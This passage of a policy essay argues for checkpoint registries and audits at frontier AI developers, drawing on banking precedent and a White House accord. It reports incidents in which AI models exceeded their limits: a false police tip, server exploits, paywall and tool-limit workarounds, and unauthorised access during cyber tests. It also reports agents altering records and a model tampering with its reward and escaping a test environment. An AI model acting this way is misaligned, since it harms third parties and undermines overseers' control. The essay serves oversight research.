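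To limit the exposure of sensitive details, developers would publish only summaries, give the details to regulators and auditors in confidence, and release information about model families after a delay. Inside the company, most staff could see a checkpoint's identifier, status and approved uses, while a small security group held the locations and access lists. This split works against the purpose of a firm-wide list, which was to let one party see everything, so at least a few people would need to see both sets of information.

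Keeping no list is not much safer, because a company that doesn't know which copies it holds can't tell which ones a thief has taken. Anthropic says it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights. An access list for each checkpoint would let an auditor confirm the reduction and notice if the number rose again.

AI agents that launch training runs may also fill in the registry forms, which has no parallel in banking. Anthropic has described case studies in which an agent altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. At Two Sigma, a person caused a similar problem. The remedy is similar for people and agents. Whoever or whatever makes a checkpoint should not be able to edit its entry. Training software could write each entry to a log that agents can't rewrite, and people could compare a sample of entries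 with the checkpoint files.

The bank precedent carries over to the routine work of knowing which checkpoints exist, where they came from and what staff may do with them. Keeping the registry secret, and keeping it truthful when models help to write it, is harder than anything banks had to manage with their inventories.

### Premise 3: the institutions exist or someone can build them

Bank inventories stayed as accurate as they did because model owners expected other people to look at the inventories. The table compares those people and their leverage with any equivalents for US frontier developers.

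| In banking | What it did for the inventory | Nearest equivalent at developers |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Could ask for the list before anything went wrong | Written reports to governments; no examiners with a standing right to visit |
| Permissions that a bank needs | Gave managers a reason to fix what examiners found | No licence to train or use a model; registration in New York |
| Independent risk staff | Validated models and could restrict their use | Evaluation and monitoring teams, whose independence is hard to judge from outside |
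| Internal audit | Looked for wrong and missing entries | Little sign of audits that cover company-wide controls |

The gap between banks and frontier AI developers is widest at the top of the table. Mehta proposes that two US bodies collect incident reports. These are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Mehta concedes that neither can currently demand the reports or enforce anything. Laws in California and New York require quarterly summaries about internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how each model has been used, but none appears to require a list of checkpoints.

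Regulators in some other industries have earlier access. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. Both arrangements depend on legislation, as bank examination does, so a developer can't create an equivalent on its own.

It can build an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as standard in finance, where auditors report directly to the board. At frontier developers they found outside tests of particular models and certificates for information security, but little evidence that anyone checks company-wide controls. They compare three kinds of audit:

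| What auditors examine | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Decision rights and board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

An audit of a checkpoint registry would fall mostly in the middle row. Ordinary IT auditors could do much of it, because comparing a list with a file store takes little knowledge of machine learning. But a yearly audit would probably be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. They discuss continuous auditing as an alternative, which would suit a registry well because software could run the comparison every night.

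### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to build some of what is missing when they signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates at first, but the six companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

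Each company has pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

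On paper, the accord's oversight looks a good deal like a bank's. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board. A bank's three lines of defence are all inside the bank too. But a bank also faces examiners it didn't hire, and the accord provides for none. A company will choose its own auditor, and it faces no penalty under the accord if it misses a deadline.

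The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Auditors are due a month before the standards, so a company may hire someone to check its controls before it has settled what they should be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the absence of any check on the auditors a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also argues for rules for the profession, partly so that careful firms don't lose work to careless ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in the matter. Desai runs a firm that offers accredited AI assurance, and accreditation rules would keep out cheaper rivals. They are still right that the result of an audit is hard to interpret without agreed criteria.

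None of the dated commitments mentions a list of models, but an auditor will need one to draw a sample from. A registry would therefore be a sensible item for the January standards. It would cost less than most technical controls, and the auditor could test it immediately by looking for weights that aren't on it.

### Who pays when a model does harm

Even with enough auditors, developers might lack the motive that banks had. A bank usually pays for its own models' errors, as JPMorgan did. When an AI agent damages somebody else's server, the developer may lose nothing, and the server's owner may never find out whose agent it was. A developer therefore has less reason than a bank to keep records that protect other people.

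Developers have their own reasons to keep part of the list. The Shenzhen team built its registry to identify which training runs had improved its scores and to trace the cause when a model got worse, and the team's report doesn't mention a regulator asking for it. But the registry lacks the restrictions and names that bank supervisors wanted. If this registry is typical, developers will maintain the technical part of each entry for their own use, but will maintain the part that protects outsiders only if an outsider asks to see it.

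The premise is therefore only partly true. Developers can build independent risk staff and internal audit within a year or so if they want to, and the accord encourages six of them to do so, but they still have no counterpart to the bank examiner. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Giving somebody outside the company a right to inspect the registry would improve its accuracy more than adding fields would.

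### Premise 4: developers can bear the cost

Listing checkpoints takes almost no work if software does it, as the example with 2,000 checkpoints showed. A team of two or three could build a registry, and Anthropic has accepted much larger disruptions than that. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which its models practise tasks, for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

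Critics will answer that the main burden is delay. If a major release comes every 110 days, holding each new checkpoint back for two weeks of tests takes up about an eighth of the cycle, and a company that waits while its rivals don't may lose far more than the testers' wages. That is a reason to separate listing from approval. A new checkpoint can be listed within seconds and enter low-risk use under a temporary exception, and only the uses that could do serious harm need to wait. If all six signatories adopted the same standard, that would also reduce the disadvantage of going first.

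Anthropic's account of the same spring contains a better objection, that human reviewers have limited attention. Its engineers were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and the flags piled up. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

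A registry that sent every new entry to a person would create the same queue, and probably the same careless dismissals. A developer could eventually hire more reviewers, but they still wouldn't read the five-hundredth entry as closely as the first. The workload is manageable only if software settles nearly all the entries and leaves a few dozen for people.

A registry could also help developers trace flawed training environments, which would offset some of its cost. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. If each checkpoint's entry listed its training environments, engineers who discovered a flawed one could find every affected checkpoint in minutes. Banks can trace a flawed component model in the same way because their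 inventories record which models feed into others.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. It groups the cases, some of which involved federal, state and local government sites, into four kinds and calls their real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often such actions happen.

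The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

The model's instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic*, 2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press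 story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

The basic purpose of a registry is to reveal models that nobody knew about. That would have achieved nothing here, because Haiku 4.5 was a named model in a planned test. It is unclear whether the registry's other fields would have helped.

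| What Claude did | What a registry entry might have changed | What needed monitoring or a technical block |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw | Very little, since nobody had asked for this | Spotting the attempt and stopping it |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A list of approved uses could have covered reading pages but not sending anything | Seeing that a form was about to go out, and that its contents were invented |
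| Got round a token or a fee to reach data | A limit to free, public data | Recognising the workaround |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its page-reading tool | A record of what the limits were for | Noticing the odd addresses |

The tip form is the strongest example in favor of a registry. The instructions listed forbidden actions, and whoever wrote them didn't think of forms. If a registry entry had listed approved uses instead, as Canada's bank supervisor prefers, someone would have had to ask for permission to submit forms on strangers' websites. A reviewer might well have refused, though a tired one might have approved "normal use of web pages" without thinking about it.

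Bank experience doesn't prepare anyone for the other three kinds. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude meets a restriction and works around it instead of stopping. A mortgage model can't do that, so a bank's restrictions on use only have to bind its staff. Restrictions on an agent must also bind the agent, and recording them in a database won't stop it from working around them. The loan software that blocks a forbidden calculation is a better precedent here than the inventory entry behind it.

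### The incidents that the first search missed

Four earlier incidents were more serious. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity test. All four tests came from the same outside partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and found the fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that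 showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This was a failure of coverage, much like a bank's search that leaves out a shared drive. A registry would have prevented it only if software had recorded whether each test was actually connected to the internet when it began. Everyone believed these tests were offline, so an entry copied from the test plan would have read "no internet access", and a search for tests with access would have missed the transcripts that mattered. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The registry should record the result and time of that check, not the plan.

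A list of outside testers would have helped even if the connection field was wrong. Once the first incident was discovered, anyone investigating could have started by looking up every checkpoint the partner had tested and every run it had made. Anthropic has since asked all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of safety practices. It can be sure of reaching them all only if it records who has which model.

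None of this would have revealed a break-in while it was happening. Anthropic admits that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer choosing between that classifier and a registry should build the classifier first, at least for models it knows it is running. The registry should come first for a forgotten variant on a rented cluster, because nobody can monitor a model they don't know about. No such case appears to be public, so it is unknown how often a registry would be the only safeguard.

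The two also work better together, because a registry entry can state who must review a test's transcripts and how soon. If the entry for the July test had allowed seven days, the review would have been overdue from 25 July, more than ten weeks before the police heard about the tip. As with JPMorgan's unfinished spreadsheet work, the deadline would need an automatic consequence, such as cutting off the test's internet access until the review is done. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.
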